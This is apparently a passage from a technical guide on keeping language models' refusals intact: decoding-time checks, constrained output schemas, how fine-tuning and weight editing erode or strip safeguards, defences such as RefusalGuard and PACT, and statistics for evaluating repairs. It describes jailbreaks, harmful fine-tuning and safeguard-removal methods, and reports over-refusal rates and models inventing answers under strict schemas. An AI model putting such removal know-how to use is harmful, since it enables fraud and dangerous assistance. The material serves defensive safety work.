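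Averaged over five models, including medical and financial ones, refusals rose from 38.1% to 91.5% on AdvBench's direct requests, but only from 19.5% to 21.0% on WildJailbreak's ready-made jailbreaks. Refusals of XSTest's harmless questions rose from 5.6% to 40.0% for one general model, Llama-3.1-8B without chat training, because the guide refused many of them itself. Replies took about five times as long, or twice as long with a single opening.

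A much simpler baseline, which forces the reply to start with set words, had similar results on that Llama model. It refused 97.7% of AdvBench requests, compared with 94.4% for ALIGNBEAM. On a set of difficult harmless questions, it refused 23.7% and ALIGNBEAM refused 22.3%. For direct requests, most of the benefit may therefore come from changing the start of the reply, however the deployer does it.

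Another approach is to keep checking the reply as the model generates it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) pauses the reply at regular intervals and inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The model then generates a test reply, which is often a refusal. If it is, the software stops the original reply. Otherwise, it deletes the test and resumes the original. A second version replaces the test reply with a linear probe on the model's activations at the marker.

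Gemma-2-9B was given the first 500 tokens of harmful answers to continue. Across four sets of requests, the unprotected model refused at most 1.3% of the time, the version with test replies refused 79% to 94% of the time, and the version with the probe refused at least 99.7% of the time. The probe also cut the success rate of four established jailbreak attacks on the same model from over 50% to 2%, and flagged only 0.4% of XSTest's harmless questions. Each check took about 25 milliseconds.

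On a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, inserting the marker restored fewer refusals, but the probe still caught nearly everything. This fits Yong and Bach's finding that such models often recognise harm and answer anyway. A deployer whose model lacks refusals should therefore probably use the probe. As with output classifiers, the software has to hold text back until it passes a check.

These methods have had little testing against adaptive attacks. SafeDecoding's results come from attack prompts prepared in advance, and Chawla and colleagues left adaptive attacks out of their study. The models tested are also mostly small and several years old. A deployer of Kimi K3.1 Pro would have to run its own attacks to learn whether the gains carry over.

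### Forbidding tokens

Constrained decoding in its strict form gives some tokens a probability of exactly zero. If A is the set of tokens allowed next, the software replaces p(v) with

p(v) / Σᵤ∈A p(u) for tokens in A, and 0 for all others.

A jailbreak can change the model's scores, but it can't make the software pick a token outside A, no matter how weak the model's refusals are.

The set of allowed tokens usually comes from a schema, which describes the fields an answer must contain and the values each can take. The answer is often in JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer schema-constrained output as a service. According to *ExtractBench* (2026), they turn the schema into a grammar that determines which tokens are valid at each step. A company hosting an open-weight model can do the same on its own server.

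How much this improves safety depends on the schema. Suppose the travel company's staff write and check 40 replies, covering matters such as late check-in and lost property. The schema has one field, which must contain a number from 1 to 40, and the company's software shows the guest the matching reply. The assistant can then send guests only sentences that staff have checked. Even a model with many missing refusals, such as M3.1 Flash, couldn't write a scam message this way.

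Now suppose the schema has one field for a topic from a fixed list and another for a reply of any text. The output will always be valid JSON, and the topic will always be on the list. But the schema doesn't restrict what the reply says, so the reply can contain the scam message word for word. A company told that its model uses "constrained" or "structured" output should ask which fields accept free text.

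Many products fall in between. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) distinguishes enforcing a format from restricting the possible answers, for instance by requiring a whole number within a given range. The travel company could let the model choose a vetted sentence and have its own software fill in the guest's arrival date from the booking system. The wording would still be safe, because the model writes none of it. If the schema also has a free-text field for reasoning, as one of the formats in that study does, the company has to hide that field from guests.

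Limiting the model to a closed set of replies guarantees the wording of each reply, but the model can still choose the wrong one. For example, it could tell a guest that a refund is on its way when it isn't. If the software pays out whenever the model picks that reply, anyone who manipulates the model into picking it can cost the company money. The company should therefore vet what each reply triggers as well as its wording.

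### Schemas with no place for a refusal

A strict schema can also prevent a model from refusing. In prose, a model can decline by starting with "I can't". If the grammar requires the answer to start with a bracket and then name one of three categories, the model cannot produce those words and has to pick a category.

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) measured a closely related problem, how often models invent answers. Usman asked 13 models how people had reacted to social media posts, but gave them only the numbers of likes and replies. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2% of trials when it answered in prose, and in every trial when the requested schema required a sentiment and had no value for missing evidence. When a grammar enforced the schema during decoding, five open-weight models invented a reaction in 98% to 100% of trials.

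A second test used support tickets for calls with no transcript. GPT-5.5 filled in the customer's sentiment in all 20 trials, typically inferring frustration from the ticket's priority and the number of earlier contacts. It never invented a customer quotation, because that field accepted free text and the model could write that none was available. Free text lets a model refuse but also lets it give a harmful answer, while a closed list allows a refusal only if the designer includes that option.

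These experiments did not use harmful requests, so they are indirect evidence about safety. They still give deployers good reason to test refusals in the format their product uses, because a model that refuses in ordinary chat might not refuse in JSON. Adding an instruction to the prompt may not help. Telling models not to infer sentiment made no difference for four of the six models that Usman tested with the required schema.

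The usual fix is to include a way to refuse among the permitted outputs. The travel company could add a status field with the values "answered", "declined" and "needs staff". This field should probably come first, so that the model chooses a status before it writes the reply. The company could also allow the reply to be empty. The writing tutor described in *Prober.ai* (2026) uses a schema that requires fields for quoted excerpts but allows them to be empty. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* guide says that programs can detect safety refusals directly. The 40-reply assistant should have one reply that declines the request and another that passes the guest to a person.

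However, many open-weight models may not decline even when the permitted outputs include a way to do so. When Usman added a value for insufficient evidence, GPT-5.5 chose it every time, but all nine open-weight models invented answers in 60% to 100% of trials. Under enforced decoding, five of the nine never used the value in the three fields that mattered, in about 200 trials. A deployer could instead ask for the decision separately, with "allow" and "decline" as the only permitted outputs, and request the full answer only after "allow". Models that can label harmful requests correctly might do better this way, though it adds a model call to each request.

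### Which products can accept the limits

Limiting a model to a fixed set of outputs suits jobs whose useful answers a company can list in advance, such as sorting support messages, choosing help articles, labelling documents and answering routine questions at a hotel kiosk. It also suits a service for children or people in distress, if a short set of careful replies and a quick way to reach a person are enough. Staff have to update and translate the replies, and users with unusual problems will need a person more often.

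General chat, translation, summaries and creative writing can't work this way, since nobody can list the useful answers in advance. Airbnb's summaries of support cases, for example, have to describe what happened in each one. A grammar can ensure that code is valid Python, but it can't rule out malicious programs. For these products, a deployer has to rely on the model's refusals and the classifiers around it, possibly with shifted probabilities as well.

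Strict schemas can also make a model worse at ordinary work. *ExtractBench* reports that accuracy can fall when a provider enforces a complex schema, and that each provider supports only some schema features. With a 369-field schema for company filings, no outputs were valid, even in structured mode. A short list of replies is much simpler, but the travel company should still check how often the model picks the right one.

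A deployer can let an assistant chat freely and still strictly limit its actions. The travel company could let it write any reply but restrict its tools to looking up a booking, changing a date and requesting a refund. The refund schema could accept only the current guest's booking number, leaving the payment system to set the amount and the destination account. A user who got past the model's refusals could then make it write a scam message, but not send another guest's money to a new account. If one of the tools sends free-text emails, the user could have it send the scam message, so the company would need to check the text with a classifier or restrict emails to vetted templates.

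## Fine-tuning a repaired model again

A repair also has to survive any later training. Suppose the travel company has trained refusals into its model, then fine-tunes it again on several thousand past conversations with guests so that the assistant writes in the company's own style. Later, it lets hotels fine-tune their own versions through its service. Anyone can also download the original weights from the developer and train them to help with fraud. The company controls both the data and the training when it customises its own model, but only the training when a hotel does so. It has no control over what an outsider does with the original weights.

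### How harmless training erodes refusals

In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested whether extra safety training beforehand prevents this. They made two repaired versions each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, one trained on 256 safety examples and the other on about 10,000. They then fine-tuned every version on everyday instructions from Alpaca, changing either all the weights or only a small set of added weights. The table gives attack success rates on direct harmful requests.

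| Model | Before | All weights, 100 examples | All weights, 5,000 | Extra weights, 100 | Extra weights, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 69.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
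| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

After only about 25 updates to all the weights, using 100 harmless examples, every model answered most of the harmful requests. The smaller repair, which used 256 safety examples, may even have made models less safe after this training, since the repaired model ended up less safe than the unrepaired one in seven of eight comparisons. The larger repair helped in five of the eight.

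Few deployers would ship the fully retrained models, though. The original Llama's score on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples, although Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild. After 5,000 examples it was 28.0%, close to guessing. Training only extra weights on 5,000 examples lowered the MMLU score by about three points, but the two repaired Llama models then answered 31% and 59% of the harmful requests. A company that checked only general ability would probably miss this loss of safety.

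Training on harmless data doesn't always do so much damage. Wang and colleagues, who had identified 50 "safety tokens" in Qwen2.5-7B, trained extra weights in that model on 5,000 harmless examples of news stories sorted by topic. Its attack success rate on HarmBench rose only from 7% to 8%. They used a much lower learning rate and fewer passes through the data than Guo's team. The task may matter too, since a model learning to write topic labels gets little practice at starting the kind of helpful answer it might give instead of a refusal.

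### Why refusals erode so easily

One possible explanation is that a few harmless examples push the weights in the same direction as harmful ones would. Guo and colleagues tested this by choosing the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training data. For the Llama model with 256 safety examples, this lowered the attack success rate from 83% with random examples to 54%, so more than half of the attacks still succeeded.

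The team then measured how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights. For each block of weights they computed the Fisher information matrix,

F = (1/N) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ,

where gᵢ is the gradient of the log-probability of the right answer to example i. For a harmful request, the right answer is a refusal. The largest eigenvalue of F measures how much a small change in the most sensitive direction can affect these answers. In Llama, a single direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity of refusals, compared with 27% for answers to science questions. After training on 100 harmless examples, the largest eigenvalue in part of the last layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals and only 1.2-fold for science.

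Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still recognises harm, but that training disrupts the last step, "routing", which turns this recognition into a refusal. When they converted the activations at each layer into token scores, the scores for refusal words still rose through the later layers after training on harmless data, but the scores for compliance words rose higher.

They also copied the last layer's activations from the repaired model into the eroded one, which restored 97% of the margin in favour of refusing. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the last layer's activations almost completely determine the next token. Copying them would restore the refusal wherever the damage had occurred.

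Asif and Amiri (*RefusalGuard*, 2026) attribute the erosion to drift in the activations. They found a small set of directions that control refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and tracked how strongly harmful prompts activated them during fine-tuning. Over 1,000 training steps, the activation along these directions fell by 32%, while the attack success rate rose from 7% to 41%. Of the five layers they compared, the drift was largest at layer 16 of 32. None of the five was among the last eight layers, so this doesn't conflict with Guo's results for the last layer.

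The damage is easy to reverse, which supports the idea that the model keeps its knowledge of harm. After harmless training on 100 examples, Guo and colleagues brought the attack success rate back to 0% with ten safety examples. After training on 5,000, they needed only 50 safety examples. For the Llama model with the larger repair, starting the reply with an apology cut the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. Li's experiments had also suggested that later training masks refusals without erasing them.

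A deployer should still be careful with such a small repair, because Guo's team didn't measure over-refusal, and it was severe when Xie and colleagues trained a different model on only ten examples.

### Preserving refusals during customisation

A deployer can also try to prevent the erosion. Asif and Amiri's method, RefusalGuard, leaves the model's weights fixed and learns small edits to its activations that improve its performance on the new task. If δ is one such edit and the columns of a matrix B are the refusal directions, then BBᵀδ is the part of the edit that could affect refusal. Training minimises

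L = L_task + λ‖BBᵀδ‖²,

averaged over the edits, where L_task is the usual fine-tuning loss and λ sets how strongly to protect refusals.

In the earlier two-number example, the refusal direction was (0.6, 0.8). An edit of (4, −3) is perpendicular to it, so the penalty is zero. An edit of (−3, −4) is equally long but points directly away from refusal, so it adds 25λ to the loss. The penalty therefore strongly discourages the second edit during training without restricting the first.

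The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B after training on three harmless datasets. Ordinary training here means training a small set of extra weights, and the attack success rates are for AdvBench's direct requests.

| Training data | Attack success, ordinary | With RefusalGuard | Task accuracy, ordinary | With RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 36.0% | 3.5% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
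| Medical questions | 35.0% | 4.0% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| General instructions | 37.0% | 4.8% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

The models lost about two points of task accuracy and kept nearly all their refusals. Gemma-2-2B lost slightly more, 3.7 points in mathematics, but its attack success rate was 5% instead of 42%. Another team should check these results because some figures look inconsistent. The paper defines exact match as a stricter measure than accuracy, yet it reports higher scores for exact match than for accuracy in mathematics.

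RefusalGuard can preserve only the refusals a model already has, so a deployer whose model has weak refusals would have to repair them first and then find the refusal directions. The deployer would also need software that applies the activation edits whenever the model runs, as with steering.

Wang and colleagues' method, PACT, constrains the model's choice of tokens instead. At each position in a training example, it takes the original and new models' probabilities for the 50 safety tokens and rescales each set to sum to 1. It then computes D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's probabilities, which serve as the reference, and the new model's. It adds λD to the usual loss, where λ again sets the strength. The method gives extra weight to the tokens that the developer's safety training had strengthened most. All other tokens are free to change with the task.

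The tests of PACT used 5,000 training examples, 10% of them harmful. After ordinary training on news stories, Qwen2.5-7B answered 95% of HarmBench's requests. With PACT it answered 13.5%, and accuracy on the news task fell only from 89.9% to 89.1%. When the task was school mathematics, PACT cut the attack success rate from 94.5% to 29.5% for Qwen, from 87% to 0% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 86% to 14.5% for Gemma-2-9B.

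Changing the reference probabilities contributed more to this improvement than the choice of tokens did, despite the paper's title, *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*. Constraining the whole vocabulary left the attack success rate on the news task at 73%. Constraining only the safety tokens lowered it to 69%, weighting the tokens lowered it to 51.5%, and changing the reference probabilities lowered it to 10.5%. A harmful training example makes even the original model less likely to refuse, so the team blended into the reference probabilities predictions that the original model had made without seeing the user's request. A deployer that is sure its data is harmless may gain little from this step.

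### When a customer supplies the training data

A hotel that fine-tunes its own version of the assistant could include harmful examples in the training data, by accident or on purpose. In Asif and Amiri's tests, ordinary training on only ten harmful examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate on AdvBench to 70.5%. When the training used RefusalGuard, the rate was 0.9%, but accuracy on school mathematics was 67%, compared with 76% after ordinary training. The travel company could use such a method because it runs the training, even though the hotel supplies the data.

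*Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (Ham, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this kind of service. The first step is to train a "refusal teacher", a copy of the model that refuses harmful requests and separates their activations clearly from those of harmless ones. The teacher then screens the customer's data, and the service leaves out any example whose prompt has an activation too similar to the refusal direction.

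The service next fine-tunes the base model, which has had no safety training. The model learns the customer's task from the remaining examples. On a separate set of safety prompts, it learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token, which give it more information than a fixed refusal would.

The researchers tested this on Llama-3-8B with 1,000 customer examples that mixed school mathematics with varying shares of harmful data. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies for each share and the task accuracy averaged over all four shares.

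| Method | No harmful data | 10% | 30% | 50% | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training, then ordinary fine-tuning | 2.2% | 16.2% | 57.3% | 71.3% | 39.3% |
| Same, with safety examples mixed in | 1.0% | 6.4% | 30.9% | 53.7% | 41.9% |
| Same as first row, but with screened data | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 41.3% |
| Refusal teacher | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 47.0% |

Most of the protection comes from screening. In the third row, screening with a version of Llama Guard that the researchers fine-tuned for the purpose kept harmful replies below 2%, with otherwise ordinary training. The refusal teacher's main advantage is better task accuracy. To use the teacher, the deployer needs the base model, which some developers don't release, as well as 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals and 5,000 harmless ones with answers.

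The screening results also somewhat overstate the teacher's accuracy. The teacher caught at least 99.9% of the harmful prompts, but these came from the same public collection as its own training prompts. Its F1 scores on prompts from other sources ranged from about 80% to 93%. It wrongly removed 2.3% of the harmless mathematics problems and 23% of harmless general instructions, so a hotel whose data covers many subjects could lose a large part of it.

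Screening also can't stop harmless data from weakening a model's refusals. When the customer's task was following general instructions, the model gave harmful replies 46.5% of the time after screening with Llama Guard and ordinary fine-tuning. Without screening, the rate was lower, at 23.7%, so these single runs are imprecise. Adding safety examples to the screened data reduced the rate to 4.9%, and the refusal teacher reduced it to 2.4%. A service should therefore both screen the data and add safety examples.

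A determined customer may also find data that passes the screen but still weakens the model's refusals. Casper and colleagues note that several studies of harmful fine-tuning used companies' fine-tuning services, without access to the models' weights. The travel company would therefore have to test each hotel's fine-tuned model, even if the data passed the screen.

### Outsiders and the original weights

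None of these methods stops an outsider from fine-tuning the original public weights. Even if the travel company published its repaired model, anyone who wanted weaker refusals could download the original instead. Casper and colleagues report that people have made thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, provide software to measure what such a person gains. The researchers, from the safety organisation FAR.AI, estimate a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" as

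E = A × C,

where A is its accuracy on questions about dangerous subjects and C is the share of harmful requests it complies with. The safety gap is E after someone removes the safeguards minus E before.

Suppose a model answers 70% of the knowledge questions correctly. With its safeguards, it complies with 5% of harmful requests, so E is 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035. Without them, it complies with 95%, so E is 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665, and the safety gap is 0.665 − 0.035 = 0.63.

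A wide gap can be a sign of good refusals. If the same model had originally complied with 40% of harmful requests, E would have started at 0.28 and the gap would have been 0.385. Repairing its refusals would widen the gap to 0.63 without making an outsider's version any more dangerous. A deployer should look at E without safeguards to judge the danger from the public weights.

The toolkit measures A with multiple-choice questions related to biological, chemical and cyber threats. Each question is harmless on its own, so models rarely refuse to answer. It measures C with 1,111 open-ended harmful requests on the same subjects. The researchers removed safeguards by further training and by editing the weights, and compared each model before and after.

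Among Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, accuracy on the biology questions rose with size from about 55% to about 85%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, but it raised compliance with harmful biology requests from under 5% for most models to as much as 95%. With safeguards, E stayed below 0.05 for every model except the 70-billion-parameter one, which complied more often than the others. Without safeguards, E grew with size. Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters showed the same pattern. Testing only the released models would therefore make most of the larger ones look no more dangerous than the smaller ones.

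The increase in knowledge is larger than these accuracies imply, because each question has four possible answers and a model guessing at random would get about 25% right. At 95% compliance, such a model would score about 0.24. A standard correction for guessing converts accuracy A to (A − 0.25)/0.75. After this correction, the largest Llama model's score is about twice the smallest one's (80% and 40%), whereas its raw accuracy is only about one and a half times as high.

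E is still an indirect measure. It combines a model's knowledge, measured on harmless questions, with its willingness to answer harmful ones, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that a model might do worse when it has to give real instructions. Removing safeguards by training lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses for larger models. Removing them by editing the weights caused almost no loss. An outsider can therefore make a model comply without making it much worse.

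### Refusals that are harder to remove

Some researchers have tried to train models so that later harmful training has less effect. Ham and colleagues retested three such methods, RepNoise, Vaccine and Booster, on Llama-3-8B without screening the customer's data. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies afterwards.

| Safety training | 10% harmful data | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.2% | 57.3% | 71.3% |
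| RepNoise | 29.9% | 67.0% | 75.7% |
| Vaccine | 5.4% | 35.0% | 57.5% |
| Booster | 5.9% | 65.1% | 75.0% |

Vaccine and Booster preserved safety better than ordinary safety training when 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, but Booster's advantage had disappeared by 30%. Vaccine kept some of its advantage, but its average accuracy on the mathematics task was only 22%, compared with 39% for ordinary safety training. RepNoise did worse than ordinary safety training throughout.

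Dombrowski and colleagues cite later research that found RepNoise and another method, TAR, to be brittle. Small differences in the attacker's training settings could defeat such methods. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most hope to make removal take a lot of resources.

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, tried to make refusals harder to remove by varying how they start. If every refusal in the training data starts with "I'm sorry", training pushes the model's activations in nearly the same direction, so an attacker who can edit the activations has to remove only that direction. Labunets measures the variety of openings as 1/f, where f is the share of refusals that use the most common opening. This measure is 1 if all refusals start the same way and 16 if they use 16 openings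 equally often.

Labunets trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different openings for the refusals. Among versions that all refused about 60% of the time, those trained with more varied openings lost fewer refusals when Labunets removed a single direction. Labunets did not test removing several directions or fine-tuning the model further, and considers varied refusals unlikely to be a complete defence.

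A deployer that writes its own safety examples could vary how the refusals begin with little extra work. This would help mainly if the deployer gives customers the weights, because users of a hosted service can't edit activations. Varied openings could also interfere with repairs that detect standard refusal phrases, such as the decoding method that Howard and colleagues tested.

Refusals are easy to remove partly because the model still has the dangerous knowledge they withhold. A developer can avoid this by filtering dangerous material out of the text used for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. O'Brien and colleagues did this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) to keep models from learning about biological threats. According to Casper and colleagues, removing material on a whole scientific field can give a model more durable safeguards, and O'Brien's filtering needed less than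 1% of the computing power used to train the model. The filtering also discarded many harmless documents.

Filtering doesn't always work. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found it ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss, and others in which filtering out toxic text or material on narrow scientific topics gave no durable protection. It is also unclear whether developers can remove knowledge of offensive hacking without harming a model's ability to defend computer systems. The ability to commit fraud would probably be even harder to remove, because scam messages need little specialist knowledge and use the same writing skills as legitimate ones, such as emails from a hotel.

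Only the original developer can realistically filter the pretraining data, because the travel company receives the finished weights and would have to repeat the most expensive stage of training to get the same effect. But the company can choose a model whose developer filtered the data and tested whether the effect lasts through further training.

### What the deployer can control

The travel company can decide who may fine-tune its model. It could limit the service to hotels whose identity it has checked, keep a record of each training job, and make each hotel's version available only to that hotel. If it stores each hotel's changes as a separate set of extra weights, it can withdraw one version without affecting the others. It loses this control if it lets hotels download the models.

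It can also decide what every training job includes. The company's own past conversations need the same screening and added safety examples as the hotels' data, because guests may have sent abusive or fraudulent messages that staff never meant to use for training.

After each fine-tuning job, the company has to test the new model and, if its refusals have weakened, repair it again. It could use a small set of safety examples or a weight patch such as SPECTRA or SDA. It also has to recompute any steering vectors and recheck any classifier, which might perform differently if the new model writes in a different style.

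Companies often compress models by storing weights with fewer digits to save memory, and this rounding can also undo part of a repair. Suppose the compressed format allows only multiples of 0.1. If the repair moved a weight from 0.51 to 0.54, both values round to 0.5 and the change is lost. Real formats are finer, and rounding affects billions of weights in different directions, so its overall effect on refusals is hard to predict. The company should therefore test the exact files it plans to serve, after compression and with each hotel's extra weights attached.

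## Testing whether the repair worked

To find out whether the repair worked, the travel company can give the repaired and unrepaired copies of its model the same prompts and compare how often each gives a harmful answer. But the settings, the choice of prompts, the grader and chance can each shift that rate by several percentage points, which is as much as some repairs lower it.

### Comparing the two versions

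The repair should be the only difference between the copies, so both need the same standing instruction, length limit, compression and temperature. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made Llama models answer more harmful requests on average, but had no clear effect on Mistral models. If the company tested the copies at different temperatures, it could mistake this effect for a result of the repair.

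The company needs separate scores for harmful requests, similar harmless requests, and ordinary tasks such as changing a booking. Scores on ordinary tasks also help it interpret the safety score. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small models on harmless datasets and gave them 1,840 harmful questions. Some models trained on multiple-choice or yes-no questions began to answer everything that way, so they might reply to a harmful question with a single letter. Llama Guard 3 labelled many of these replies unsafe, which made the models look more dangerous when they could no longer answer properly. A grader that looks for useful harmful content could instead count a broken model as well repaired.

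The company should test the repair on prompts it did not use to build or tune it. Suppose it tries 20 steering strengths, each with a true attack success rate of 10%, and tests each on a separate set of 300 prompts. The lowest of the 20 measured rates would, on average, be about 7% by chance alone. The company should therefore choose the strength with one set of prompts and then test that choice once on another. The second set should preferably come from a different source, because prompts from one benchmark tend to resemble each other. Han and Takahashi did not use a different source in their tests.

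Since both copies answer the same prompts, the company can also see which answers changed. Suppose it tries 400 harmful requests and gets these invented results:

| | Repaired copy safe | Repaired copy harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Original safe | 300 | 20 |
| Original harmful | 50 | 30 |

The attack success rate falls from 20% to 12.5%. If b is the number of requests that the repair fixed, c the number it broke and n the total, the improvement is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

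√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Here the improvement is 7.5 percentage points and the standard error is about 2.1, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.5 to 11.5 points. With 40 requests in the same proportions, it would run from about −5 to 20, and the company couldn't tell whether the repair had helped. Someone should also read the 20 answers that became harmful. If most of them concern refunds, the repair may have made the assistant worse at handling refunds, which the company cares about most.

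The scores for harmless requests and ordinary tasks need confidence intervals too. If both copies complete 90% of 200 booking tasks, the company might report no loss of ability, but a test of that size could easily miss a loss of three or four percentage points.

### The same recipe can give different models

Training also involves chance. A number called a random seed can determine, for example, the order of the training examples. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on two harmless datasets, repeating each run with five seeds. They then gave every version the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, a benchmark covering 44 kinds of risk.

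In the most extreme case, after four passes through the data, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model answered 73% of the harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another, with the same data and all other settings. Most of the gains from SDA, the reusable weight patch, were smaller than this nine-point difference. Scores also varied when the researchers ran the benchmark five times on one unchanged model, generally more for fine-tuned models than for the originals.

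The travel company ships one set of weights, so it only needs to test that set, not models trained with other seeds. But it can't assume that the same recipe will make the next hotel's version equally safe. Anyone who claims that one repair method is better than another should train several models with each and report the spread of results.

The number of passes through the data can matter as much as the seed. In tests by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, harmful answers generally became more common in the first two passes and then rarer again. By the fifth, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before fine-tuning, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was safer. But in experiments by Fraser and colleagues, fine-tuning always made the models substantially less safe, and more passes never reversed the damage. The two teams share several members but used different training data and,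 for their main results, different judges.

### When the judges disagree

Few companies can have people read every test answer, so most use another model as a judge. Han and Takahashi used three judges, built on Qwen (27 billion parameters), Llama (8 billion) and Gemma (4 billion). Each judge assigned each answer one of two labels, such as "refusal" and "accept". All three assigned the same label to only 22.4% of the 275,966 answers from models with the SDA patch.

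That is low, given that three judges flipping coins would all agree 25% of the time. The Qwen and Gemma judges agreed on 36.2% of answers, below the 50% expected from coin flips. These figures include multiple-choice questions, on which the judges agreed more often, so agreement on the safety tests was presumably even lower. At least one judge seems to have often misinterpreted the instructions or applied a different standard.

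Han and Takahashi used the majority label for their main results. They also recalculated the safety gains for the same model answers using each judge's labels alone. The table shows the average change in the safety score, in percentage points. A positive number means the patch made the models safer.

| Patched models | Majority | Qwen judge | Llama judge | Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | +8.5 | +12.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
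| Qwen3-1.7B | +3.5 | −3.0 | +2.0 | −22.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.3 | +0.3 | −3.8 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +5.6 | +1.2 | +7.0 | +4.3 |

For three of the four families, at least one judge used alone would have shown a loss instead of a gain, although some of the reversals are tiny. The single-judge figures omit three of the smaller models, so they aren't perfectly comparable with the majority-vote figures. The size of the gain also depends on the scoring rule. For the Llama-3.2-1B models, it is 26.6 points if an answer counts as safe whenever any judge calls it a refusal, but 1.2 points if a program looks for standard refusal phrases.

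A little algebra shows why the reversals are troubling. Suppose a judge catches a share s of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones. If the true rate of harmful answers is p, the judge reports

q = sp + f(1 − p).

A judge with s = 90% and f = 5% would report 22% for a model whose true rate is 20%, and 5% for a model that never gives a harmful answer. If s and f are the same before and after the repair, the measured change is

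q₂ − q₁ = (s − f)(p₂ − p₁).

A judge that does better than guessing has s above f. If its error rates are the same before and after the repair, it makes an improvement look smaller but, apart from sampling error, can't make it look like a decline. So if a real improvement looks like a large decline, the judge was worse than guessing or its error rates changed with the repair. The rates could change if a repaired model explains at length why a request is dangerous and the judge mistakes the explanation for an answer.

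To fix this, the company could have two employees grade 200 or 300 answers from each copy, without knowing which copy wrote them, and use the grades to estimate s and f for each copy. Han and Takahashi instead had another AI system check the majority's labels. It agreed with 79% of the labels on HarmBench answers but only 53% of those on answers about hacking. They treat the sizes of their gains as rough, which seems right.

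A judge trained on human labels can do much better. SORRY-Bench supplies one trained on 2,640 labelled answers. Its agreement with people was 81% on Cohen's kappa, where 0% is chance-level agreement and 100% is perfect agreement.

Accurate judges can measure different things. SORRY-Bench's judge checks whether the model did what the user asked, while Llama Guard checks whether the text is harmful. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied both to models fine-tuned on Alpaca's general instructions, their results didn't match. A model can comply without doing much harm, as in one of Fraser's tests, where a Llama model "fulfilled" a request for hate speech with essentially harmless text. A Mistral model's answer to the same request was highly toxic. The company should decide whether it wants to prevent compliance or harmful text before it picks a judge.

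The judge also has to grade everything a user could see. The cloud company Ubicloud compared Claude Opus 4.8 with three open-weight models and found some responses in which the final answer was acceptable but the chain of thought contained a secret or disallowed content. A benchmark that graded only the answer would have passed these responses. Ubicloud is a vendor reporting its own tests, but Microsoft found a similar gap between R1's reasoning and its answers.

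### What a clean result proves

Suppose the repaired model gives no harmful answers in n tests. If each test had the same independent chance p of failure, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 95% confidence, the failure rate is below about 3/n.

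| Tests | Harmful answers | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

A run of 300 clean tests, meaning tests with no failures, supports only the claim that the failure rate is below 1%. An attacker with a 1% chance on each independent try has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. To show that this chance is less than 5%, the company would need to show a failure rate below about 0.05%, which takes roughly 5,800 clean tests.

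The limit applies only to prompts like those in the test. If the company tried 300 plain requests in English for scam messages, it has learned very little about requests in Portuguese, disguised requests or requests for malware.

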